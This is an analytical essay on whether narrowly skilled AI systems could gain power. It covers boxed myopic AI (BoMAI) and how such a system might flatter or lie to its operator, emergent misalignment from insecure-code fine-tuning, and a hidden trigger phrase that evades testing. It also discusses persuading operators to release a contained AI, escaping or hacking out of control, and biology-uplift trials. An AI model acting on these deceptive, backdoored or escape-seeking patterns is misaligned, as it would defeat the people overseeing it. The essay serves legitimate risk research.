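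The example in his proof is easy to check with ten possible outcomes. An agent chooses between two options. The first lets it rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. The second lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/4, leaving the rest at 1/12 each. An agent that wants only to avoid one outcome will choose the first option and rule that outcome out. An agent that wants only one outcome will choose the second, because it gives a 1/4 chance of that outcome, while the first gives at most 1/9. No ranking of the two options by power would predict both choices.

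Tarsney makes an exception for absolute or nearly absolute power. An agent that could bring about almost any outcome with near certainty would do well whatever it wanted, so most agents would find such power tempting unless they had to give up a great deal to get it or were already doing well. A theorem prover without a bank account doesn't have that option. It would have to begin with small steps that have drawbacks and risks, and the general theory predicts much less about those steps.

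### Starting with no power

*Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (Gans, 2018) models those early steps. The economist Joshua Gans starts from Nick Bostrom's example of an AI that aims to make as many paperclips as possible and ends up using all the world's resources. He imagines an economy in which the strong can take whatever the weak own. When people first switch it on, the paperclip AI knows something about paperclips but can't take anything from anyone. It has to spend resources to become stronger.

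Whether the AI then takes everything depends on how many resources it must use to overpower people. Suppose people own 100 units of resources, spread evenly from the weakest person to the strongest, and the AI must use 40*y*<sup>2</sup> units to overpower the weakest fraction *y* of them. Its net gain is 100*y* − 40*y*<sup>2</sup>, which grows all the way to *y* = 1, so it overpowers everyone. If it must use 100*y*<sup>2</sup> units instead, its net gain peaks at *y* = 1/2, so it overpowers only the weaker half.

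Each step also uses resources the AI has already taken, so it needs a way to get its first resources without spending any. Gans notes that philosophers usually suppose it would persuade people or trade with them. A specialised prover can't persuade people. It has something valuable to sell, but selling it would require a concept of what a buyer is.

Gans then argues that a clever paperclip AI might choose to remain weak. He assumes that an AI can improve itself only by switching on other AIs with specialised goals, and that gaining power requires a specialist in gaining power. Such a specialist would soon be stronger than the paperclip AI that created it, and would take that AI's resources along with everyone else's. The paperclip AI therefore faces the same control problem that people face with AI, and leaves the specialist switched off.

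This result depends heavily on the assumption that new skills come only in separate machines with their own goals. Gans acknowledges that the danger returns if a single AI can learn to gain power while keeping its original goal. A general-purpose model already combines many of the relevant skills, so it doesn't need a separate specialist to supply them. The argument also requires the AI to foresee that the specialist would act against it. A system with a poor understanding of the world might activate the specialist by mistake.

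### Rewards that end when the door opens

Designers can also try to make outside power useless to a system by giving it a *myopic* objective. Such an objective covers only a short period, so a plan that takes longer to produce results has no value to the system. Carlsmith explains that long-term aims give a system time to gain power and use it, and can justify temporary sacrifices such as behaving well until people trust it. A myopic system has less reason to seek power or make such sacrifices, which is why Armstrong and O'Rourke would reward an oracle only for its current answer.

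Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, turn this idea into a design called BoMAI, short for Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence. The computer sits in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives it rewards between 0 and 1. When the operator opens the door to leave, the episode ends. Their informal argument has four steps:

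1. BoMAI chooses actions only to maximise its reward in the current episode.
2. It can't affect the outside world until the operator leaves, which ends the episode.
3. By then it has already received all of that episode's rewards.
4. Nothing it could cause outside would therefore increase the reward it is trying to maximise.

Unlike the limits on Alice's computer, this arrangement allows long, useful answers. The operator may leave with a cancer treatment or a world-changing business plan, but nothing that happens afterward affects BoMAI's reward.

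BoMAI learns partly by letting a human mentor choose its actions for whole episodes. It does this more often when it expects to learn more, so the mentor's role shrinks as its uncertainty falls. Cohen and colleagues prove that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would. The proof assumes that BoMAI initially gives the correct model of its surroundings some probability. To guarantee this, BoMAI must simulate an enormous range of possible worlds, which takes far too much computation to be practical. Cohen and colleagues offer the algorithm as a guide for designing systems that people could build.

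The four-step argument has a gap because BoMAI acts on its beliefs about its rewards, and those beliefs could be wrong. Suppose the operator also copies each reward into a record outside the room. From past episodes alone, BoMAI can't tell whether its reward is the number the operator typed or the number later in the record, since the two have always matched. If it believed its reward was the number in the record, it might try to persuade the operator to change that number after leaving the room.

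Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) address such errors in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* by making BoMAI favour world models that need little memory. A model that tracks events outside the room needs more memory than one that covers only the room. They have to assume that this difference is enough to eliminate the mistaken models, and they test the assumption empirically instead of proving it. Even if the assumption holds, BoMAI becomes unambitious only eventually, so the theorem doesn't rule out ambitious behaviour in its early episodes.

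The operator is also inside the room. If flattery or a plausible lie earns a higher reward than an honest answer, BoMAI has an incentive to use it before the door opens. Cohen and colleagues say the operator is there to widen the range of tasks BoMAI can learn, and they don't count the operator as a safety measure.

Developers also can't write an objective directly into most modern systems. They train a system until it behaves well, and it may learn a different aim that produces the same behaviour during training. Carlsmith gives the example of an AI trained to leave mazes whose exits all have a green arrow. It may learn to look for green arrows instead of exits, and so go the wrong way if someone moves the arrow. Similarly, rewarding a system episode by episode doesn't guarantee that its aims are limited to the current episode. Carlsmith expects training on tasks with many successive steps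 to produce longer-term aims by default. He adds that a very capable system could do a lot of harm even in a short time.

### Does narrow training produce a narrow system?

AlphaGo's training taught it only about Go. It received board positions and produced moves, so even a badly distorted objective could only make it play strangely. Many newer systems instead start as general-purpose models, which developers then *fine-tune*, or train further on examples of one task. Carlsmith mentions GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI, which learned from general text before developers adapted it to jobs such as coding. The adapted model may only ever be used for one task, but it still contains much of what it learned about people, money and computers.

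Fine-tuning a language model on a narrow task can change how it behaves elsewhere. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with a program and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. The examples contained nothing about politics, violence or the future of AI. The researchers then asked the model open questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, about 20 per cent of its answers were *misaligned*, meaning hostile to people or contrary to what its developers intended. In some, it said that AI should enslave humanity. The original GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers.

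Models that Betley and colleagues fine-tuned on secure code stayed normal, and so did models fine-tuned on the same flawed code in conversations where the user had asked for it for a computer security class. The flawed code was therefore not enough to cause the change. A plausible explanation is that the models that changed had learned to play a character who deceives people, and kept playing it when the subject changed.

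Later experiments found the same effect with other training data. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), researchers fine-tuned models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous suggestions about extreme sports. Up to 40 per cent of their answers to general questions were then misaligned. The effect appeared even in a model with half a billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. OpenAI researchers found that fine-tuning an affected model on a few hundred harmless examples largely restored its normal behaviour.

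These experiments measure what models say, and a model that talks about ruling the world on one attempt may give a pleasant answer on the next, so they are weak evidence that narrow training produces a steady pursuit of power. They are much better evidence that the task a model was trained for is a poor predictor of how it will behave outside that task. Unlike a program such as AlphaGo, a prover built by fine-tuning a general-purpose model can represent most of what Minsky's agent needs to know.

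Ordinary testing may also miss the problem. Betley and colleagues trained another version to write flawed code only when the request contained a trigger phrase. It gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions when the phrase was present and seemed normal without it, so a developer who didn't know the phrase would probably have found nothing wrong.

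## Which single skills convert most readily into power?

If a specialised system or its owner seeks influence outside the system's domain, the chances of success depend on what the system's one skill is. Superhuman skill at fraud converts into power more readily than superhuman skill at Go, because fraud brings in money, which can buy most other things.

### Bostrom's superpowers

The best-known list of skills that bring power comes from Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's summary of the relevant chapter, sets out his six "cognitive superpowers" and what an AI could do with each:

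- *Intelligence amplification:* make itself more intelligent.
- *Strategizing:* reach distant goals and overcome opposition.
- *Social manipulation:* win support, influence what people do and escape their control.
- *Hacking:* steal computers, money and infrastructure, or escape from its own machine.
- *Technology research:* create weapons, surveillance or space transport.
- *Economic productivity:* earn money to spend on everything else.

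Neither theorem proving nor game playing appears on the list, although proofs could contribute to technology research.

Bostrom counts a skill as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation. A system that could beat any single human hacker wouldn't qualify if the world's security engineers, with all their software, could keep it out. Carlsmith similarly argues that an AI could outperform the best individual workers and still lose to the best organisations, which will have good technology of their own, including other AI systems.

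Bostrom also thinks that strength in a few narrow areas could be enough for an agent to eventually take over much of the accessible universe. But he assumes that the agent is patient, careful and unopposed, and opposition is most of what makes power hard to get.

Readers of *Superintelligence 8* argued over a good test case for economic productivity. One imagined an AI that can only place buy and sell orders, but does it so well that it ends up with trillions of dollars. Another replied that, rather than tolerate this, the world would close the stock markets or make traders come to the exchange in person and sign on paper. A third was more worried about an AI that ran a shipping conglomerate, because it would know how to deal with the physical world.

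The trading AI's fortune would exist as records that banks and exchanges keep, and governments can order those institutions to freeze an account. Money is very useful as long as other people honour it, but it gives an AI little protection against people who have decided to stop it. The AI would also need another skill to spend its money on anything but more shares. Its owner would gain much more power from the same trades, because the owner could spend the money on lawyers, lobbyists and engineers.

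### Danger without superintelligence

In *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* (2018), Kaj Sotala reasons that people worry about superintelligence because it would have the abilities needed to take over the world. An AI that had those abilities but was poor at everything else would, he argues, be just as worrying. He calls these abilities *crucial capabilities* and concentrates on social manipulation, cyberwarfare and biological warfare. The abstract of the full chapter, *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, adds that such capabilities could emerge anywhere between near-term "narrow" AI and superintelligence.

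Sotala notes that how good a system must be at one of these skills depends on the defences it faces. For example, how skilled it must be at biological warfare to threaten the world depends on how well the world can detect and treat disease.

Sotala distinguishes two levels of success. Bostrom's *decisive strategic advantage* is enough to dominate the world completely. Sotala's own term, *major strategic advantage*, means enough to pose a catastrophic risk, which he defines as one that could kill at least ten million people. A system with only a major strategic advantage might act despite a poor chance of taking over, because it expects a rival AI to move first if it waits. A skill too weak to conquer the world could therefore still lead to a disastrous attempt.

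Sotala chose his three examples for the damage they could do, but causing damage isn't the same as gaining power. To gain power by releasing a disease, a system would usually have to threaten to release more, which requires communicating with people and convincing them that it will carry out the threat.

Carlsmith likewise argues that specialised systems can be very dangerous. A system skilled at hacking and copying itself could spread widely, one skilled at science could design a virus, one in control of automated weapons could fire them, and one skilled at manipulation could swing an election. He still thinks specialisation reduces the danger. A system excellent at one kind of scientific research but poor at hacking, persuasion, investing and military strategy seems to him much less dangerous than a broadly skilled one, and about as useful for curing cancer.

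His specialised systems are much less limited than AlphaGo because he assumes they have strategic awareness. They are specialised only in what they do better than people, so his argument doesn't apply to a system that knows nothing outside its specialty. His weapons example also depends mainly on access, since a system that already controls weapons needs little skill to use them.

The other examples differ in how much outside help they need. A virus design has no effect until a laboratory makes the virus. A hacking system can act through the same network connection it uses to look for targets, and a persuasive system has an effect as soon as somebody reads its words.

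### Persuasion

A persuasive AI system needs only a way to communicate and a person who will pay attention. It could then get almost anything people can give, including votes, donations, passwords and, if it is isolated, a network connection.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI models with human experts at persuasion. They ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations involving 6,923 people. The AI persuaders were general-purpose models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, instructed to persuade by providing information.

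In the first three experiments, each participant rated their agreement with one of ten British policy positions on a scale from 0 to 100. They then discussed the position by text with a person or an AI, typically for about 14 minutes, and rated their agreement again. The researchers didn't tell them which kind of partner they had. A comparison group chatted with ChatGPT about something unrelated to politics, and the table gives the average change in agreement relative to that group.

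| Persuader | Preparation | Shift in agreement (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | None | 4.7 |
| 19 professional canvassers | Saw the issues seven days ahead | 6.9 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | About three hours of practice in the tournament | 7.2 |
| 56 elite debaters | About eight hours of paid research, plus practice | 8.3 |
| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | About eight more hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 |
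| AI models | Written instructions | About 12.9 |

The debaters included four world champions, they chose the issues themselves, and the most persuasive of them won £1,000. The coaching tool let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Even so, Hackenburg and colleagues found nobody among the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments who was reliably better than the average AI. Of the participants who initially opposed the position, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to people in the different human groups.

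The AI's advantage seems to come mostly from speed and volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and began almost at once, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers made the AI write at roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of checkable factual claims in its conversations fell from about 37 to about 12. Across the groups of people and AI models, the number of claims predicted persuasiveness very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did.

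An operator can take away much of an oracle's advantage over human persuaders, in practice as well as in theory, by limiting the length and speed of its replies. But the slowed-down AI still did as well as some of the best debaters in the world, so short replies don't guarantee protection against manipulation.

The fourth experiment tested whether persuasion also affected how much money people gave away. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to one of 18 professional canvassers. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the same charity. Compared with an unrelated chat, the AI increased the average donation by about 21 pence and the canvassers by about 7 pence.

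Most of the effect on opinions had faded when the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after the conversation. Among the people who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. In the donation experiment, neither effect was detectable after about four and a half months. Fading matters less if the system needs only one decision, such as a transfer of money, than if it needs people's support for years.

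The conditions were also unusually favourable to the AI. The participants had agreed to take part for pay, so it had their attention for a quarter of an hour. A million such conversations would take about 233,000 hours of people's time. An AI company could run enough copies of a model to hold them, but a million voters would still have to want to talk. Hackenburg and colleagues add that platforms check who may use them, which could keep an AI from reaching the people it is meant to persuade. The AI's human rivals in the experiments were strangers to the participants, so it may not be more persuasive than a friend or a family doctor.

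Changing someone's opinion about British policy is also very different from getting an operator to hand over a password. The operator may expect manipulation, have instructions to refuse, and risk losing their job. The experiments are good evidence that AI systems can persuade ordinary people on ordinary questions, but much weaker evidence that one could persuade an operator to release it from containment.

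In these experiments, people also decided what the AI argued for. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore expect the influence to go either to whoever can deploy the most persuasive systems or to the companies that build them, since those companies can decide which positions their models defend. Cheap persuasion might also help small charities compete with rich ones.

### Hacking

Successful hacking could give an AI system money, information, computing power or control of machinery. But the system needs a connection to the computers it targets, or at least to software that handles its output. A system on an office network may be able to reach thousands of targets, while one on a sealed computer on the Moon can attack only the equipment that receives its radio signal.

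Unlike most skills, hacking also yields more access. A system that breaks into one computer can use that computer's connections and permissions to try to break into the next, while a theorem prover gains no new access by solving a problem.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, measured this ability with a 32-step attack on a simulated network. One version of a model completed the whole attack in three of ten runs, and a later version did so in six of ten.

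If the model had only one try at each step and the same chance of success every time, it would need to succeed at about 96 per cent of steps to complete three runs in ten, and about 98 per cent to complete six in ten. A model can often try again, so these figures only illustrate how failures add up over a long attack. With only ten runs, luck could account for the difference between the two versions. Still, the results establish that a current model can carry out a long attack without a person directing each step.

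They don't establish how it would do against a well-defended company. Carlsmith points out that a system's attacks should be judged against the defences of its own time, and defenders will have AI systems too. They can also disconnect a machine once they notice an intruder. A system skilled only at hacking may be bad at avoiding notice, because that partly depends on predicting what people will find suspicious.

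Stolen money and hijacked computers are also less useful than they look. A thief has to move and spend the money without being caught, which takes knowledge of banks and laws. Running a large AI model on hijacked computers requires enough suitable hardware, and the owners may notice their machines slowing down. Some of the most valuable targets are machines that can act in the physical world, so a hacking system could gain more as people automate more factories, vehicles and power grids.

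### AI research

Skill at AI research could let a specialised system develop the skills it lacks, though it gives the system no direct power over people or machines. *Superintelligence 8* gives the example of an AI that is good at AI research but poor with people, and that builds its own social skills.

In Bostrom's takeover scenario, a single narrow skill, improving AI, leads to all the others. Researchers build a "seed" AI that helps them to improve it. At some point the AI contributes more to its own improvement than they do, and it may then develop all the superpowers it didn't already have. Making a long-term plan, behaving well to avoid suspicion and escaping if necessary all come after that.

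Suppose a specialised system can write training programs and design experiments on small neural networks, but can't hold a conversation. If its operators let it train a new model on a large collection of human writing, the new model would not have the same limits. It could learn about people, money and computers, even though the system that trained it had no knowledge of them.

To do this, the system would need data, many powerful chips and permission to use them for long enough to train a large model. A factory for advanced chips costs billions of dollars. Carlsmith notes that better capabilities may also require trial and error, some of it limited by the speed of real-world processes, and that improving a system could take even more resources than creating it did. An AI researcher confined to one sealed computer could improve its programs, but it could train only models small enough for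 that computer.

Skill at AI research also does little to help a system that lacks connections. A broadly skilled successor in the same sealed chamber might make better use of the radio link, for instance by being more persuasive, but somebody would still have to connect it to something else. The successor may also have different aims, the problem Gans described for his paperclip AI.

AI companies have published figures on how much of their own research AI does. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company accepted into its software in May 2026. Before February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. In September the company reported that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February.

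Both figures come from the company, which used its own models to rate who led the work. Humans also supervised the work that Claude led. The share of code is a poor measure of Claude's contribution to progress because a few lines that test the right idea can matter more than thousands of routine ones.

OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. But Help Net Security reported that people had needed to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully.

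In an independent test, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the questions behind two unpublished research papers. The agents did all of the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases are too few to estimate a success rate, but like the earlier evidence, they suggest that agents in mid-2026 were much better at carrying out experiments than at reaching conclusions that experts would accept.

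These figures describe general-purpose models working inside companies that supply the chips, data and permission. So far, skill at AI research has mostly given power to those companies, by helping them build better products sooner. It would give power to the AI itself only if the AI had its own aims and could influence its successor without its supervisors noticing.

### Why one skill may not be enough

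A 2025 study by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, counts against the idea that any one of these skills would be enough for the worst outcome. In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, RAND's researchers conclude that an AI would need four things together to threaten humanity with extinction:

- the aim of causing extinction;
- a connection to the physical systems that could cause it;
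- the ability to persuade or deceive people, so that they help it and fail to detect it;
- the ability to keep running without people to maintain it.

One of the researchers argues in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that simple arithmetic makes extinction look harder to cause than many people believe. For example, a disaster that killed 99.99 per cent of eight billion people would still leave 800,000 alive.

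Only the third item on RAND's list is one of Bostrom's superpowers. The first is an aim, the second is access, and the fourth would require mines, power stations and factories that run without people. A system with a single skill would therefore start without most of what it needs.

An AI system with one strong skill might use it to gain the other capabilities it needs. A hacking system could break into physical systems, a persuasive one could ask people to connect it to such systems, and an AI researcher could build a successor that does both. But each of these steps can fail. If a system needs three more capabilities and has an independent 50% chance of gaining each, it has only a one-in-eight chance of gaining all three. The odds are better if success at one step makes the next easier, as when a system that has won over one official uses that person to reach another.

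Causing extinction is also much harder than gaining power. Human rulers have a great deal of power even though they depend on other people for food, electricity and soldiers. An AI that controlled a bank or a political party wouldn't need to outlive humanity, as long as people kept maintaining its computers. They might do so willingly if it paid them or if they didn't know what it was doing. RAND's list is therefore good evidence against a quick route from one skill to extinction, but it leaves open whether one skill could bring a more ordinary kind of power.

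A system with only one skill would gain power most readily through persuasion, hacking or AI research, because success at any of these can make up for something else it lacks. Even then, it would probably need people or other machines to supply the missing skills. Carlsmith warns that a well-coordinated set of specialised systems can behave like one general agent, so an operator who checks each system separately could miss what they can do together.

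Theorem proving and game playing don't make up for other limits in this way.

| Skill | Access it needs | What success could bring | Limits it could help to remove | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Conversation with people who have something to give | Votes, money, passwords, support | Lack of access, if a listener can grant it | AI shifted opinions more than elite debaters did, but most of the effect faded within months |
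| Hacking | A connection to the target's computers | Money, information, computing power, control of machines | Lack of access, as far as the network reaches | Two versions of one model completed a 32-step simulated attack in 3 and 6 of 10 runs |
| AI research | Chips, data and permission to train models | A more capable successor | Lack of skills | Anthropic reports that Claude leads 26 per cent of its AI research, under supervision |
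| Theorem proving | People who supply problems and use the proofs | Knowledge that its owner can use | None directly | Hundreds of new results, many of them not yet checked |
| Game playing | A game and an opponent | Victory in the game | None | Programs far stronger than any human player at chess and Go, with no influence beyond the board |

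## What happens when people act on a narrow system's output?

Suppose a program can locate underground copper from seismic records but can do nothing else. A prospector with no money can at most sell the information, but a mining company with drilling rights, rigs and credit can open a mine. People have to supply the labor, money and legal authority to act on the program's output, so power goes first to those who have both the output and these resources.

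Secrecy affects who gains from a narrow system's output. If a system locates copper and only one company knows where it is, that company can buy the land cheaply before the owner finds out. If everyone knows, the landowner gains most.

A narrow system needs no aims or connections to affect the world through people who act on its output. But those people have to believe the output, have the resources to act on it and do so correctly, and they can fail at any of these.

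### From a protein's shape to a medicine

Protein-structure prediction is a good example of how long this can take. A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids, which folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. A program such as Google DeepMind's AlphaFold takes the order of the amino acids and predicts the shape. To get from there to a medicine, people have to do roughly the following:

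1. Choose a protein that plays a part in a disease.
2. Predict or measure its shape.
3. Find a molecule that should attach to it and change what it does.
4. Make the molecule and test it in cells and animals.
5. Test it in patients.
6. Get a regulator's approval, manufacture it and persuade doctors to prescribe it.

The program does only the second step. No simple checker can confirm its answer, as one can with a formal proof. Proteins move, so even an accurate prediction of one shape may miss the shape that matters for a medicine.

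Software can help with the third step too. Sotos describes how, early in the covid-19 pandemic, Oak Ridge National Laboratory used the world's most powerful computer for 24 hours to predict how well a billion compounds would bind to the virus's proteins. The predictions left far fewer candidates, which still had to go through slow clinical tests.

If a medicine takes ten years to develop and the search for a molecule takes one of those years, an instant search would save at most one year. Better predictions could save much more time if they also prevented later failures. For example, a company that needed to test five molecules in patients for each success, instead of ten, would run half as many trials.

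DeepMind has published a large, free database of predicted protein structures, so knowing a protein's shape gives a drug company little advantage over its rivals. Companies that can pay for trials have the advantage, and regulators can still refuse to approve their drugs.

### A person with a savant

Sotos argues that, for any given dangerous tool, a person with specialised ("savant") software will pose the threat before a superintelligence does. Bostrom had imagined a superintelligence that designs a plague and tricks people into making it. Sotos replies that malicious people already exist and could design and make a plague sooner, using savant software and their own laboratories.

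He adds that the specialised software has to come first, because a superintelligence by definition excels in nearly every domain, including biology. But this shows only that the biological skill can't arrive later than the superintelligence. Both could arrive together in one general-purpose model, as the mathematical results of 2026 appear to have come from general-purpose models rather than specialised provers.

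Sotos also tries to measure how much a superintelligence would add to the danger. Suppose *N* people can each end civilisation, each has a chance *P* of doing so in any year, and they act independently. The chance that civilisation survives for *y* years is then (1 − *P*)<sup>*Ny*</sup>. Setting this equal to one half gives the median survival time:

median survival = ln 0.5 / (*N* ln(1 − *P*)) ≈ 0.693 / (*N* × *P*)

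If 3,000 people each have a one-in-a-million chance per year, *N* × *P* is 0.003 and the median is 231 years. Adding one more person, or one superintelligence with the same *P*, shortens the median by one part in 3,001, or 28 days.

| People able to end civilisation | Median survival | Time lost if one more joins them |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | about 23,100 years | 745 years |
| 3,000 | 231 years | 28 days |
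| 30,000 | 23 years | less than 7 hours |
| 180,000 | 3.85 years | about 11 minutes |

The last row uses Sotos's count of people who wrote at least five papers on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015. The loss shrinks roughly with the square of *N*, so he concludes that a superintelligence would matter little in a world where many people could already end civilisation.

The arithmetic is correct, but the conclusion depends on measuring the danger in lost years. A newcomer adds about the same one-in-a-million yearly risk in every row. The loss looks trivial in the last row because civilisation already has so little time left. If governments reduced the 3,000 people to 30, which is the kind of protection Sotos wants, the same newcomer would shorten civilisation's remaining time by 745 years instead of 28 days.

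A superintelligence might also be far more dangerous than one biologist. Sotos considers one with a 5 per cent yearly chance of ending civilisation, which he equates to 50,000 people. He thinks a world with 50,000 such people is more likely, and nearer, than software with the goal of killing everyone. But adding the superintelligence to his original 3,000 people would cut the median time until civilisation ends from 231 years to about 13, while adding it to 180,000 people would cut it only from 3.85 years to 3. His conclusion therefore depends on the number of people, *N*, being very large, and he has only rough proxies for that number.

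Civilisation's survival gives some reason to doubt the largest figure. If 180,000 people had each had a one-in-a-million chance per year of destroying civilisation since 2015, it would have had only about a 14 per cent chance of lasting eleven years. This suggests that fewer people have the ability or that each is less likely to use it, though it doesn't refute the estimate.

### Independence and a fixed list of tools

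For a given *P*, the assumption that people act independently is close to the most pessimistic one possible. If there were instead a one-in-a-million chance each year that all 3,000 people act, and otherwise none did, each person's yearly chance would be unchanged, but the median would rise to about 693,000 years. Real behavior falls between these cases, since people may share a cause or copy one another, and a failed attempt may lead the police to stop the next one.

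Assuming independence is much less reasonable for AI, because one system can advise everybody. If an AI doubled the chance for each of the 3,000 people, it would halve the median to about 116 years without acting itself. Counting the AI as one more person omits this effect. Sotos recognises it for savant software, which he expects to increase the number of capable people, but a superintelligence could have the same effect.

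The formula also treats *P* as constant, although new weapons would raise it and new defences would lower it. Sotos lists nuclear weapons, engineered plagues, climate change and the disabling of networked systems as present dangers, and nanotechnology and killer robots as possible later ones. He reserves the last entry, "new inventions", for a superintelligence. His claim that people with savants come first holds only for tools that they and a superintelligence could both use, so it doesn't cover new inventions.

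Sotos answers that a superintelligence wouldn't need new inventions if people had failed to guard against existing dangers. That is a good reason to guard against them now, but new inventions would matter more once people had. He also expects biological defence to lag behind attack, partly because repairing life is harder than breaking it. But defences do change. A November 2026 digest, Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*, lists new American rules on ordering synthetic DNA, meant to deter bioterrorism.

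### Novices in a laboratory

Whether software raises *N* depends on how much of its advice people can put into practice. AI helps novices a great deal with tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Chen Bo Calvin Zhang and colleagues found that novices with access to several large language models (LLMs) were about four times as accurate on biology questions as novices who had only the internet. The novices with LLMs also beat trained experts on several tests, according to Scale Labs, which ran the study with several partners.

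But the novices didn't get everything the models could offer. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that on a test of laboratory troubleshooting in virology, experts averaged 22 per cent and novices with AI 28 per cent, while the latest models scored between 55 and 61 per cent on their own. The novices may have used older models, which could account for part of that gap.

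In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested how access to LLMs affects novices' work in a physical laboratory. They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience and randomly gave 77 access to LLMs and the internet, and 76 access to the internet alone. Participants worked for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They had a fully equipped laboratory but no instructions beyond the goals and safety training, and had to work out which materials to use.

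The core sequence had three tasks: keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus. Four people with LLMs completed all three (5.2 per cent), compared with five people without them (6.6 per cent). Two more successes would have given the LLM group the higher rate. The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with LLMs cutting the success rate by about three-quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

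Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 and 40 per cent. Fewer participants succeeded, so the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not have a very large effect on novices, but poor evidence that they had no effect.

The partial results suggest a modest benefit. In the cell task, 68.8 per cent of the LLM group succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the others. A larger share of the LLM group also reached each of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, except one. After seeing the data, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that LLMs would make success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, by Active Site, the non-profit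 that ran the trial, similarly concludes that a large effect was unlikely but that there were signs of a small one.

### Unskilled hands or bad advice?

One explanation for the weak result is *tacit knowledge*, know-how that is hard to put into words. In *Tacit Knowledge*, Olvera compares biology to plumbing or surgery, which people learn by watching a practitioner and failing repeatedly. She says students sometimes need more than 50 attempts to transfer a small amount of liquid correctly. If this is the main obstacle, improving written advice won't help much.

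*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) replies that the term covers skills of very different difficulty. A beginner can learn basic manual techniques within weeks, but may need years to learn to diagnose a new kind of failure. The results of the cell task partly support this. Hong and colleagues had expected the task to be hard because it relies on sterile technique and on judging cells by eye, yet more than half of the group without LLMs completed it. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, which suggests that some of this knowledge is easier to show than to write down.

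The models also gave bad advice. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examined the participants' conversations and notebooks, looking at a part of the DNA task that needs no manual skill, choosing the right pieces from a supplied collection. Of the 60 people in the LLM group who asked for materials, the original analysis counted 56 as having chosen correctly. Only 12 went on to build the right product, so the problem seemed to be a lack of manual skill.

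But many of the 56 had asked for wrong pieces along with the right ones. According to the notebooks, 27 people used the wrong pieces in their last attempt, and another four used the right pieces with the wrong method. Only 29 people could have succeeded, so the success rate at the manual stage was 41 per cent (12 of 29) rather than 21 per cent (12 of 56). Those 29 may have been unusually careful, and the others might have done worse even with good advice.

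Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes. Newer models could therefore help novices more, though only another trial can show how much. In May 2026, Hindustan Times reported that Active Site planned to publish a follow-up later that year.

The trial was easier than a real attempt to make a weapon in some ways and harder in others. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials and tested the tasks separately. Outside the trial, a novice would have to find equipment and combine the steps. But a determined person could also take longer than eight weeks and ask other people for help.

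Experts had expected the models to help much more. Before the results came out, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 people, including virologists, biosecurity experts and forecasters with good records (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The median forecast was 12 per cent success without LLMs and 27 per cent with them. The virologists were the furthest off, predicting 30 and 40 per cent.

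Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters to estimate the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or do a trillion dollars of damage. The median estimate fell only from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent after the forecasters learned the trial's results. They would raise it to 0.7 per cent if a repeat of the trial found that 25 per cent succeeded with LLMs and 5 per cent without. These are judgments about a rare event, but they imply that even if LLMs made novices five times as likely to succeed in the laboratory, the risk would rise by much less than five times.

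### Biological design tools

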